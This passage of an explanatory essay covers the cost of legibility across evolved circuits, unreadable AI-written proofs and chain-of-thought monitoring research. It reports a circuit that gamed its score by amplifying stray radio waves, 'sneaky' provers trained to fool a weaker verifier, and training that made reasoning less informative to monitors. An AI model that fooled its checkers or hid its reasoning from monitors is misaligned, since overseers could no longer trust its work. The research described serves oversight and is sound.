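A search does not select for designs that tolerate conditions it never tests. Thompson's circuit worked over the range of about 10°C to which the chip was exposed during the search. The output began to flicker when he warmed the chip to 43°C or cooled it to 23.5°C. Moving the circuit to another part of the same chip cut its score by about 7%, but another circuit from the final generation worked almost perfectly there, and 100 more generations restored full performance.

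The design rules that make digital circuits legible also protect them against these problems. An engineer normally makes every signal settle at 0 or 1 before another part of the circuit uses it, so small differences in temperature or between chips don't affect the answer. Thompson had dropped those rules so that the search could use everything the silicon did, including properties that differ from chip to chip.

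Other evolved circuits had the same weakness. The researchers Bird and Layzell, quoted in Salon, found it hard to establish how a set of evolved oscillators (circuits that produce a regular wave) worked. Replacing the transistors with nominally identical ones changed the frequency by as much as 30%.

Dharna and colleagues describe one of Bird and Layzell's circuits that earned a nearly perfect score as an oscillator. The researchers found that it was actually picking up radio waves from computers in the laboratory and amplifying them. The scoring program sampled the output for only 2 milliseconds, too briefly to distinguish this from real oscillation. Without the researchers' discovery, this useless circuit would have counted as a successful design that nobody understood.

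A human expert may also know about a danger that nobody thought to include in the score. In a 2022 experiment that Dharna and colleagues describe, an AI controller amazed physicists by keeping the hot plasma in a Swiss fusion reactor stable for two seconds. But it used magnetic coils meant for another purpose, which put heavy mechanical strain on the machine, and the physicists asked DeepMind's researchers not to use that strategy again. The researchers retrained the controller without those coils and lost little, because it could still control the plasma. Only somebody who understood the reactor could have known to rule out the dangerous strategy.

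### Freeform devices for light

Nanophotonic devices steer light with structures smaller than its wavelength, and engineers increasingly let a computer choose the whole pattern. Schul and colleagues explain that even a device 2 micrometers across, divided into cells 20 nanometers wide, has about a million cells. If each cell is either filled or empty, there are 2^1,000,000 possible designs. The computer can calculate from two simulations how changing each cell would affect performance. It then adjusts all the cells at once and repeats the process several hundred times.

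The resulting patterns often look like Swiss cheese. *The hidden dimension in nanophotonics design* (Lalanne and Miller, 2026) asks whether such devices can tolerate imperfections and how close they come to physical limits, but it doesn't test either. Schul and colleagues report that devices from these searches are highly sensitive to small manufacturing variations and often contain features too small for a commercial factory to make.

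Their review also describes a remedy that does not require anyone to understand the pattern. The computer can score each design as drawn and with slightly too much or too little material etched away, so that only patterns that work in all three versions do well. Another method predicts the shape the factory will produce and scores that. Engineers at Google designed a device that separates four wavelengths of light and found that it performed consistently on 34 chips. In an earlier test at a commercial factory, four kinds of device varied by 0.6 decibels either way, or about 15% of the light.

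Thompson had proposed much the same method in 1996, scoring every circuit on about ten chips from different batches, held at different temperatures. Illegible designs therefore do not have to be fragile, but this method protects them only against variations that engineers know about and have the resources to test.

Designs that people understand can also perform better. Lalanne and Miller describe a project, which Miller worked on, to design a device for augmented-reality glasses that would scatter one wavelength of light from many angles and let everything else through. A computer search found patterns that worked for light arriving within 12 degrees of straight on. The researchers then designed a structure with only two adjustable dimensions, and it worked up to 45 degrees.

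At first the simple structure had a worse overall score because it scattered too much unwanted light. The researchers recognized that this light behaved like reflections from a thin film, which a coating can suppress. With the coating, their design beat the computer's on every measure. A new search that included coatings might have done even better, so the result does not prove that the legible design was the best possible. But the researchers had to understand the physics to realize that a coating was worth including, much as the NASA engineers had to know why four arms would not work.

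### How often do unfamiliar designs win?

Famous cases can't answer this question, because people retell them for being surprising. Dharna and colleagues chose their 26 accounts for the same reason, and people rarely write about the thousands of searches that ended in a familiar or bad design.

In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) also counted the failures. They tested six AI agents, systems that use a language model to write and run code, on six machine-learning tasks such as classifying pictures and forecasting the weather. Each agent tried each task with and without a set of human papers to consult, which made 72 trials. The researchers had also collected 327 published human entries for the tasks. They described every method as a list of choices, one for each stage, and measured the distance between two methods as the number of stages where their choices differed.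 If a method did not fit into the stages at all, they classed it as outside the human design space.

About 45% of the agents' methods made the same choices as some human method, and another 28% differed from a human method at only one stage. Only 23 methods, about 3%, fell outside the human design space, and none of them reached the top quarter for its task. In five of the six tasks, the agents' best method differed from a human one at no more than one stage. In the sixth, weather forecasting, the agents' best method differed at three stages, and its error was about 5% lower than the best human method's.

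If the unfamiliar methods had been as likely as any others to reach the top quarter, the chance of all 23 missing it would have been 0.75²³, or about 0.1%. The evidence is weaker than that because one agent could submit up to ten versions of the same idea, so the 23 results may not be independent. Still, it counts against the view that AI systems generally do better by abandoning human methods.

A method that resembles human ones can still be hard to understand. The agents matched or beat the best human result in 10 of the 72 trials, and in all 10 their best method combined the predictions of several models. Combining predictions is also what makes Breiman's random forest a black box. An engineer might recognize every stage of such a method and still be unable to trace how it reached a particular prediction.

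The agents also searched differently from Thompson's algorithm. They had learned from human writing, and each could have at most ten methods scored in 24 hours. Thompson's algorithm ran about 250,000 tests and used no knowledge of how people design circuits. Yang and colleagues' result therefore applies best to AI that makes a few informed attempts, roughly as a human engineer would. Searches that can easily test thousands of candidates, as in radio chips and photonics, have more chances to find a design that no engineer would recognize.

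## What do unreadable AI proofs show about research?

A readable proof establishes the same theorem as an unreadable one, so insisting on a readable proof, if one exists, doesn't weaken the result. The legibility tax is only the work of finding that proof and writing it down, and the delay until someone does. Levent Alpöge chose not to wait, and released his and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis as 17 million lines of Lean code. Mathematicians immediately had a certain answer, but no explanation of it.

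### Checked within a day

Alpöge also had a prose draft of about 60,000 pages, Landymore reports, and suspected that most of it was unnecessary. At 50 pages a day, a person would need more than three years to read it. Alpöge had first given its length as more than 250,000 pages, a figure that TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* and Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, both repeated, but he called it a joke three days after giving it. He thought it inappropriate to post such unreadable "slop", and he could not write a shorter version because he was still absorbing much of the mathematics himself.

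The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the code the next day, and the Lean Focused Research Organization and the Mathlib Initiative endorsed their statement. Their checks answered four questions that Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had posed eight days earlier for any AI-written proof in Lean, as Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, recounts. The Lean and Mathlib communities gave these answers:

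1. Does the formal statement mean what mathematicians mean by it? The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. Does the code compile? Dozens of people compiled it and got the same result.
3. Does the code prove that statement? Volunteers put the statement in a separate file, and two independent tools confirmed that it matched the theorem Alpöge had proved.
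4. Could the proof exploit a bug in the checker? Several checkers in different programming languages accepted it. Two of them come with their own formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

None of this required anyone to follow the argument. Experts normally need months or years to review a paper on a problem this hard.

On the same day, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a second proof of the same hypothesis, a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and that the mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. Mathematicians could vouch only for the first proof, even though they couldn't read it.

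### What people can explain so far

The code's first readers had little to guide them. Only one of its about 175,000 files contained comments, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, an article by Jay (2026) in the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The final argument made up only 6.6% of the code. The rest built the tools for it, including whole theories missing from Lean's library.

Volunteers nevertheless worked out the overall plan quickly. The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as inputs, and it states that apart from some trivial exceptions the function equals zero only at inputs whose real part is 1/2. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the proof into 14 components and summarizes it in three steps:

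1. Take a certain weighted sum over the primes up to x. Prove that it stays below a ceiling only slightly higher than √x, at every point of some very long stretches of numbers. A stretch that starts at 10,000 runs to 1,000,000, and such stretches occur as far out as anyone likes.
2. Show that a zero with a real part above 1/2 would break the ceiling. A zero at 0.6, for example, would make the sum swing by roughly x^0.6, and when x is a trillion that is about 16 times √x. So there is no such zero.
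3. Use the function's symmetry. Any zero to the left of 1/2 would have a mirror image to the right, and step 2 has ruled those out.

Number theorists understand the last two steps well. The first is the difficult one, and the readable accounts explain why its bound settles the question without proving the bound. Rubinstein deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a bound of this kind, but the bound rests on the thirteen unproved hypotheses in his guide. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation and states that it does not establish the arithmetic bound it needs. The proof of the bound is the part number theorists would most like to reuse on other problems. Many mathematicians are interested in the proof of the hypothesis. Hundreds crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk on it, as Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann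 hypothesis* describes.

Readable accounts also need their own checks. Torres cites a paper on OpenAI's earlier result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In it, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof did not match the written proof that came with it. So when a checker accepts the code, that doesn't show that an essay describing the code is accurate, particularly if an AI wrote both.

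### Does a proof have to be understood?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, the philosophers De Toffoli and Duede argue that a proof must be something people can grasp, share and learn from, and that the AI output does not yet qualify. They value proofs because readers can, in principle, check every step themselves instead of taking someone's word for the conclusion. Mathematicians also share the ideas in a proof and use them to extend the subject. De Toffoli and Duede concede that in practice mathematicians trust one another outside their own fields, and that human proofs often contain gaps and small mistakes.

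Their point about relying on nobody's word is the weaker of the two. Anyone with a good desktop computer can now rerun the check on a shortened version of the proof in an hour or two, and has to trust some software but no other mathematician. The point about ideas is harder to answer, because rerunning a checker doesn't teach anyone number theory.

The opposing view is that a result can be used once it has been checked. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, stresses that the several checkers leave little room for error. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Torres cites, regards a Lean certificate as the strongest check available, though he expects that distilling the ideas will take years. To apply a theorem, a mathematician needs only its statement. In 1976, for instance, Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime,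 but he could guarantee its answers only by assuming a generalized form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge's proof covers that form too, so mathematicians can now rely on the test without reading the proof.

Each side is right about a different use of proofs. People who want to apply a theorem need to know that it is true, which a proof checker can establish. Adapting the proof's method to a new problem requires understanding the proof, which a checker doesn't provide, so how much is lost depends on how long people take to understand it.

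### A first draft or a permanent condition?

Another result in number theory suggests that it can arrive quickly. In early October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written proofs, including one that Landau–Siegel zeros do not exist. These are hypothetical zeros of L-functions, which generalize the zeta function. They would be real numbers very close to 1, about as far from 1/2 as a zero could be. Mathematicians had tried for decades to rule them out.

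Within five weeks they had posted a series of ever simpler proofs, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* reported. Ben Green of Oxford worked out an elegant version in conversation with OpenAI's model Astra, and said he claimed no human originality for it. Others refined Green's version with Astra and Anthropic's Opus 5.5. One of them, the Cambridge undergraduate Kevin Barreto, got the proof down to three pages. He was trying to use more elementary, classical tools, and the shorter length was a by-product.

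The Riemann proof has also begun to shrink. Volunteers first tried to delete code that the final theorems never used, but that removed at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a complete rewrite in two editions. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The readable edition has about 300,000, along with documentation and a guide to its structure. Making the proof easier to follow took about four times as much code as making it short. Even so, the readable edition is nearly 60 times shorter than what Alpöge released, so most of the original code was not needed for correctness or understanding.

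Using the 250,000-page figure, Jay estimates that the compact edition corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. With 60,000 pages, the same method gives about 310. Both estimates are rough, since code written to be short probably packs more into each line.

These cases are good evidence that much of the illegibility comes from the first draft. When an AI searches for any proof at all, readability isn't part of the goal, and a second pass aimed at readability can be very effective. But these two results are famous, and most results get far less effort. Many of the other proofs from October may never get a second pass, and would then stay unreadable even if simple versions exist.

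A theorem may have no short proof. Suppose every provable statement had a proof no longer than some limit that a computer could calculate from the statement's length. A computer could then decide whether any statement is provable by trying every proof up to that limit. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can do this for every statement, so some theorems have only enormously long proofs. Nobody knows how many of the theorems that mathematicians care about are in this group.

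A short result can also be hard to understand. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic's model Fable found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old claim about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. Weinreich (2026) notes in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics* that people can easily verify the counterexample by hand but find it much harder to see where it came from.

### Tao's five stages

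The mathematician Terence Tao had anticipated the problem. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, warned in August that mathematicians might soon have a verified proof of a major result that no human understood well enough to explain. He divides the path from an open problem to settled knowledge into five stages:

1. *Generation*: somebody finds a proof.
2. *Verification*: somebody establishes that it is correct.
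3. *Exposition*: somebody writes it so that others can follow it.
4. *Acceptance*: other mathematicians referee the result, absorb it and use it in their own work.
5. *Canonicalization*: the result enters the textbooks in its natural generality, with the right proof in place of the first one.

Tao calls the work that follows verification "proof digestion." AI and proof checkers have sped up generating and verifying proofs far more than digesting them, so he expects correct proofs to pile up unread. Generating them is already cheap. In one trial he cites, four AI systems between them earned passing grades on seven of ten unpublished research problems, at a computing cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. A week of a specialist's time to referee one of those solutions will often cost more than the computing did.

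Canonicalization is the slowest stage, and Tao considers it the most valuable. Many applications become possible only after mathematicians have fully digested a theory, and AI systems learned from the textbooks that earlier digestion produced. Yet referees work largely without credit, and prestige goes to whoever proves a theorem first. Tao wants mathematicians to give more credit for digesting results and less for proving them first. He also proposes that authors publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, and that mathematicians treat a proof nobody can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

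If Alpöge had applied that rule to his release, he would have had to withhold the proof, and Rubinstein, Holtz and the volunteers would have had nothing to study. The rule works better for journals, because a journal can delay publication until somebody can give the talk, while the code is already public for anyone to work on.

Authors can also make a proof easier to understand before they release it. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, published the day the Riemann proof appeared, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how "digested" they were. The most digested, about the Euler equations for fluids, came with a human-readable proof. The second, about Navier–Stokes, had a paper whose strategy was clear but which still needed proper writing. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, came last. Alpöge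 had worked on all three, so using AI did not alone determine how readable a proof was, although the Riemann argument was also probably the hardest to write up.

Weinreich rejects the idea that digestion can replace finding and writing proofs. He argues that mathematicians best understand the work they have written up themselves, and that few will want to spend their careers checking large numbers of AI papers. He points out that Tao's own explanation of the Jacobian counterexample reported thoughts that an AI had generated. He compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of at least a draw in one game without having to work out any moves.

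The objection applies to people who pass on an AI's explanation without examining it, but not everyone does that. Bryce Kerr of the University of New South Wales, who assembled one of the Landau–Siegel proofs, told Quanta Magazine that he asks an AI for the main ideas, tries to fill in the details himself, and asks it questions when he gets stuck. That looks much more like learning from a colleague. It is an open question whether this leaves a mathematician with as much understanding as writing the proof would have, and anecdotes can't settle it.

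Better AI writing may not solve the problem either. Tao observes that AI-written proofs often dwell on trivialities and hurry past the new ideas. The first theorem in Alpöge's prose draft, for example, began with the trivial observation that a number other than 1/2 is either greater or less than 1/2. Tao expects AI to improve at exposition, but he warns that a text can also be too polished. Human authors tend to leave signs of where they struggled, such as an apologetic remark or an unusually careful lemma, that show the reader where to slow down. If an AI removes these signs along with the typos, the proof can be easy to read but hard to learn from. As a young man, Tao covered Jean Bourgain's difficult papers with frustrated notes, and he came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through them.

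Asking readers how easily they can follow a text is a flawed way to measure legibility, because an over-polished proof would score very well. It would be better to test whether readers can find a planted error or adapt the argument to a slightly different theorem.

### Why engineers can't always wait

Mathematicians could put off understanding the Riemann proof because they had an exact statement to check it against, which also made the proof safe to rewrite. Sernau's team replaced more than 99% of the code but left the theorems unchanged, and Rubinstein reports that six checkers accepted the new proofs. An engineer who asks an AI to simplify an unreadable program seldom has such a reliable check. Tests cover only some of the possible inputs, and formal verification requires an exact specification, which nobody has written for a requirement such as "flag suspicious orders".

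An exact statement can also be the wrong one. *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI* (Klowden and Tao, 2026) gives the example of Fermat's last theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in natural numbers when n is greater than 2. Mathematicians assume that a, b and c are at least 1. If an AI allows zero, then 0³ + 1³ = 1³ is a solution, and a checker will accept this as a disproof of the theorem. Number theorists had vetted the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before Alpöge used it, but a specification that a company writes for a single project will rarely get that much scrutiny.

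Delay in understanding is also more dangerous in engineering. An unread proof does no harm before someone explains it, and the theorem will not change in the meantime. But a company's program handles real orders as soon as it is running, and it may need repair before anyone understands how it works.

Engineers can still borrow a method that mathematicians developed for earlier computer-assisted proofs. Many mathematicians at first distrusted the proofs of the four color theorem and the Kepler conjecture, which involved calculations too long to check by hand. Klowden and Tao describe how mathematicians learned to confine such calculations to a few clearly stated lemmas and keep the rest of the argument readable. A company could likewise use an unreadable sorting routine inside a readable program, because a few lines of code can confirm that the output contains the same items in the right order.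 This would not work for a routine that decides which customers deserve credit, because no short check can show whether its decision was right.

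## What does it cost to make a language model's reasoning checkable?

When a reviewer can't quickly check whether an answer is right, they have to judge the reasoning behind it. Language models usually write out their reasoning, but people may not be able to follow it. The term "legibility tax" is based on a measurement by Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI, who trained a model to write maths solutions that a much weaker model could check.

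### The prover-verifier game

Kirchner and colleagues call the model that writes solutions the prover and the model that checks them the verifier. They define checkability by two properties:

- *Completeness*: for every problem, the prover writes a correct solution and the verifier accepts it.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every incorrect solution, even when it comes from an equally capable prover that is trying to fool it.

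A useful verifier must accept correct solutions and also be sound, meaning that it rejects incorrect ones, because it could meet either requirement alone by simply accepting or rejecting everything. No real model meets either requirement perfectly, so the researchers aimed for high rates of both.

The prover and verifier both came from the GPT-4 family, but the prover had taken about 1,000 times as much computing to build. The researchers used grade-school maths problems with known answers, and repeated these steps for several rounds:

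1. Train the verifier on correct and incorrect solutions to the same problems, so that it learns to score the correct ones higher.
2. Train the prover by trial and error in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, it earns one for incorrect solutions that the verifier scores highly.
3. Add the new solutions to the verifier's training material and start the next round with a fresh verifier.

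OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) shows how the sneaky solutions changed from round to round. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from the first round contained the error 5 × 9 = 36. One from the third round used 3 × 5 = 15 for Shawna's age, which made her father 75. All the arithmetic in the second solution is right, so a reader has to go back to the problem to find the mistake.

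Kirchner and colleagues prove that an idealized version of the game reaches a stable outcome exactly when completeness and soundness hold. If some incorrect solution could still fool the verifier, the sneaky prover would use it, and the verifier could do better by learning to reject it. The proof assumes that the provers can write any solution, which real models can't, so it doesn't guarantee that training will reach that outcome.

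### Twenty points of accuracy

To test how legible the solutions were to people, the researchers gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was correct. They collected nearly 16,000 judgments.

For comparison, the researchers also trained a prover only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and late in training they became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still correct. According to OpenAI, people made nearly twice as many errors when judging these solutions as when judging less optimized ones. The helpful prover's solutions were as easy to judge at the end of training as the original model's.

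The helpful prover solved about 60% of the problems, compared with about 80% for the prover trained only for correctness. OpenAI says the game achieved half of the possible improvement, which implies that the original model solved about 40%.

A 20-point loss in accuracy is a large sacrifice for fewer errors in review. Suppose each prover attempts 1,000 problems, and the legible one gets 400 wrong while the other gets 200 wrong. If reviewers misjudge 10% of the legible prover's solutions and 20% of the other's, they accept 40 wrong answers from each, but they accept 540 correct answers from the legible prover and 640 from the other. If the 10% rate stayed the same, the legible prover would have more correct answers accepted only if reviewers misjudged more than 32.5% of the other prover's solutions. This assumes that reviewers are equally likely to misjudge right and wrong solutions, and it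 ignores the extra time they needed for the less legible ones.

These early figures come from models that have long been surpassed, tested on problems that are now very easy for AI. They are not an estimate of the legibility tax on a current model.

Even for those models, 20 points may be an overestimate. The prover used the same text to work out the problem and to explain its solution, so training it to be legible may have interfered with solving the problem. The reward also gave a fixed penalty to any solution that the verifier scored below average, even a correct one. Kirchner and colleagues tried another reward that put correctness first, but the sneaky prover did not become steadily easier to resist, so they did not test that version on people.

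However, the experiment may make the solutions look more legible than they were. Kirchner and colleagues tested sneaky solutions on people only in a pilot with ten contractors. The contractors' accuracy on these solutions fell as the models' training went on. The researchers say the pilot may be flawed, because the contractors saw the rounds in order over a month and may have learned or grown tired. It is still unclear whether the training protects people from misleading solutions.

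### How strong should the checker be?

The results also depended on the size of the verifier. Training went much the same way when the verifier had been made with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the computing used to make the prover. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover wrote nonsense, such as answering "385 dollars" when asked for a man's age.

A verifier as large as the prover did not work well either. The prover solved many problems, but its solutions were hard to read, and the verifier did not get better at resisting sneaky solutions. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a very weak verifier cannot check the work at all, and that the sneaky prover can easily predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself. They can't rule out that better training settings would have helped.

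If this is right, a developer can't make a model's work legible to people just by using the best available model as the checker. The checker has to be weak enough that the prover must spell out its steps, but strong enough to follow them.

### Solving first and explaining later

Kirchner and colleagues suggested using one model to find the answer and another to make the first model's working readable. Kim and Lee built such a system. They also separated checkability from correctness by redefining completeness so that the verifier must accept every solution with a correct answer, but the prover does not have to answer every problem correctly.

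Their "decoupled" game has three steps:

1. Train a solver only to get correct answers, then leave it unchanged.
2. Train a translator to rewrite the solver's solutions. In its faithful role, it must keep the solver's answer. In its sneaky role, it sees the true answer and must argue convincingly for a different one.
3. Train a verifier to tell correct translations from incorrect ones, and repeat.

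On 1,024 test problems, the solver scored 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after, a difference of about one problem. A prover that Kim and Lee trained with the ordinary game scored 22.3%, up from 9.6% for the untrained model. That gain was about a quarter of the solver's, compared with half in OpenAI's experiment.

The gap between 22.3% and 56.9% probably overstates the benefit of using two models. Kim and Lee did not let the ordinary prover reason before writing its solution, and they acknowledge that this could be another main cause of its poor score. A fairer comparison would let it reason privately first.

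The experiment also used small, old models. The solver and translator were versions of Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, and the verifier had 1.5 billion. Kim and Lee observed that translations generally became shorter and more structured, but they did not test whether people could judge them more accurately. This matters because the translator also preserves wrong answers, which the solver gave 43% of the time, and an orderly explanation of a wrong answer helps only if the reader can find the mistake.

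A translation also might not describe how the solver actually reached its answer. This is harmless for a maths problem, where a valid argument is enough. But suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's address, and a translator justifies the decision by citing a low income. The justification might be reasonable, but it would hide the use of the address, which is what the lender most needs to know about. For decisions like this, someone has to be able to understand the solver's original reasoning.

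### Using a smaller model for longer

A chain of thought can help people check a model's reasoning even when nobody has trained it to be a good explanation. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) measures how well a monitor, usually another language model, can predict properties of a model's behavior from its reasoning and actions. In one kind of test, researchers add a hint to a problem and check whether the monitor can tell that the hint changed the model's answer.

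The score is the rate at which the monitor catches cases that have the property, multiplied by the rate at which it clears cases that don't. A monitor that catches 90% and clears 80% scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero because it clears nothing.

Models that reasoned for longer tended to be easier to monitor, and model size also had an effect. A larger model does more calculation for each word it writes, so it can do more of its reasoning in internal numbers and less in the text. OpenAI therefore trained a series of models, using about 100 times as much computation in the initial training of the largest as in that of the smallest. It gave them all the same further training in maths, science and coding, and compared them at equal levels of performance.

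A small model that reasoned for a long time could match a larger one that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. But it needed more computation each time it ran, and OpenAI calls this extra computation a "monitorability tax".

OpenAI also compares the small model with the same large model when the large one reasons for longer. If both use the same amount of computation, the small model is easier to monitor but somewhat less capable, a loss OpenAI calls small. OpenAI marks multiples of computation for a few examples on a chart but doesn't give a typical figure, and the tradeoff will depend on which two models a company is choosing between.

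The computation for an answer is roughly the computation per word times the number of words. Suppose, as an invented example, that a large model uses 100 units per word and writes 1,000 words, for a total of 100,000 units. A model a tenth of the size uses 10 units per word but needs 30,000 words to do equally well, for a total of 300,000. A company using the smaller model would pay three times as much for computation, which is a tax of 200% by Leike's measure. If the smaller model needed only 10,000 words, the tax would be zero.

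The longer answer may also take more time, which OpenAI's comparison omits, and the monitor has 30 times as much text to read. A company that needs an answer in seconds might care more about the delay than the computing cost.

The evidence for the trade-off is preliminary. OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of the middle-sized models noticeably didn't fit the pattern of the others. OpenAI also measured capability on tasks similar to those in training, so the small models may do worse on unfamiliar work.

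A company may not have to pay for extra reasoning on every answer. OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions about what it had done made the model easier to monitor, especially if it had reasoned only briefly at first. A company could ask these questions only when an answer looked suspicious, though OpenAI has tried just a few kinds.

### Keeping the reasoning in one language

A model's reasoning is sometimes hard to read because the model switches languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI, describes an earlier model, R1-Zero, trained mainly by rewarding correct answers. Training raised its accuracy on a hard maths competition from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was difficult to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese.

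For the next model, R1, DeepSeek began with thousands of examples of readable reasoning and added a reward for staying in the target language:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words

A chain of thought with 80 English words out of 100 would score 0.8 on an English problem. DeepSeek added this score directly to the rest of the reward, so the model could get a higher reward by using the problem's language more consistently, even if its answers did not improve.

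To test how the language reward affected performance, DeepSeek trained a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model with and without it. Without the reward, the model mixed languages more and more as training continued. The model trained with the reward kept its language consistent, performed comparably in maths and did slightly worse in coding.

The tax therefore seems to have been small, but DeepSeek did not run the comparison on the full-sized R1. The reward also covers only one aspect of legibility, since a model could write entirely in English and still be impossible to follow.

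### Changing or limiting the training

Developers can also affect how easy a model is to monitor by choosing what to train it on. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026), in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, studied two small models as they were trained with rewards for correct answers. They used the same kind of score as OpenAI, averaged over several tests.

Including tasks about following precise instructions helped most. Without them, the two models reached peak scores of 0.542 and 0.420. When the researchers followed 600 steps of ordinary training with 600 steps of instruction tasks, the peaks rose to 0.639 and 0.566. This took 1,200 steps in total, 50% more than the 800-step ordinary runs. Most other mixtures improved overall capability, but training on instruction tasks alone did not, so a developer would probably want both kinds.

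Monitorability improved mostly in the first 300 training steps. When the researchers trained only on maths, the monitorability score rose by 0.11 over those steps and then fell by 0.04. Most kinds of training kept making the models more capable after that, so a developer who stopped at the most monitorable point might have to give up some later progress. Xiong and colleagues also found that letting models write longer reasoning during training could improve performance while reducing the gains in monitorability. OpenAI's result concerns how long a finished model reasons, so the two findings don't conflict, but developers can't assume that more reasoning always improves monitorability.

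Xiong and colleagues cite several studies in which rewarding a model directly for satisfying a monitor made its reasoning less informative. Developers may do best to avoid such training to keep the reasoning useful, but they then lose any improvement in behavior that it would have brought.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) lists readable language among the things developers should track. If training makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, further training might repair some of the damage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports a method that substantially restored monitorability in models after other training had reduced it, for example by compressing their reasoning. The method also helped models that had not lost any. If it works on the largest models, a developer could pay for an extra stage of training instead of giving up the earlier one.

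### Why the prices can't be added up

These experiments kept different things constant, so their results are in different units.

| Experiment | What stayed the same | What changed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirchner and colleagues | Original model and type of problem | Training also rewarded convincing a weak verifier | About 20 points of accuracy |
| Kim and Lee | The solver | A second model rewrote its solutions | 0.1 points of accuracy, plus the computation for rewriting |
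| OpenAI, equal capability | Performance | A smaller model reasoned for longer | More computation |
| OpenAI, equal computation | Computation per answer | A smaller model reasoned for longer | A small loss of capability |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | Original 7-billion-parameter model | Training also rewarded using one language | Little change in maths, slightly worse coding |
| Xiong and colleagues | Original model | Instruction tasks followed ordinary training | 1,200 training steps instead of 800 |

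A company could compare some of these costs by converting lost accuracy into computation, as Leike proposed. The type of cost would still matter, because extra training is mostly a one-time expense that a developer can spread over billions of answers, while longer reasoning adds an expense every time someone uses the model.

The benefits differ too. Kirchner and colleagues got solutions people could judge quickly, OpenAI got behavior that was easier to predict, and DeepSeek got text in a single language. A lender that wants to know why a model rejected an applicant can't settle for text in a single language instead of more predictable behavior just because it requires giving up less.

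### How readable is the reasoning now?

Models' reasoning may already be quite readable without any of these measures. Five models from 2025 scored between 97.3% and 99.9% of the maximum for legibility on a 0-to-4 scale that Emmons and colleagues devised at Google DeepMind. They did almost as well on "coverage", which measures whether the text contains every step a reader would need. DeepSeek-R1 scored 99.2% for legibility, although it occasionally switched to Chinese.

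Emmons and colleagues graded only correct answers to difficult problems, because a model can often solve easy ones without writing out its real reasoning. Google's own Gemini models did the grading and reliably gave lower scores to text the researchers had scrambled, but that doesn't show that a person could use the reasoning to find a subtle mistake.

Some of the same models score lower on a more demanding test. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models longer and longer portions of a chain of thought and recorded how often they reached the right answer. If the reasoning leaves out important steps, a weaker model should struggle to continue it. The study covered about 84,000 chains of thought from 12 open models on maths, science and logic problems.

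OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but came second to last on this test. Emmons and colleagues had given it 99.7% for legibility. Its reasoning was short and easy to read, but apparently left more for a weaker reader to work out.

More accurate models tended to do worse, though the correlation was weak (−0.39). Kimi-K2-Thinking, one of the most accurate, came first. The correlation doesn't measure the legibility tax, because the models came from different developers and differed in many other ways. Measuring the tax requires training the same model with and without pressure to be legible, as Kirchner and colleagues did.

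A reviewer who reads every step of a model's reasoning may still misjudge which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) estimated how much each step in a chain of thought affected the answer, and compared this with how important the step appeared from the text. Important steps were reasonably easy to identify when the answer was wrong, but very hard when it was right.

AI companies have no common scale for the legibility of their newest models' reasoning. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* found in November 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish evidence about legibility but define it differently. Google DeepMind reports results in line with the paper's recommended measure, an average score from 0 to 4. Until the others do the same, customers can't use the companies' own figures to tell whose model is easiest to follow.

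## How much does human review slow AI-assisted engineering?

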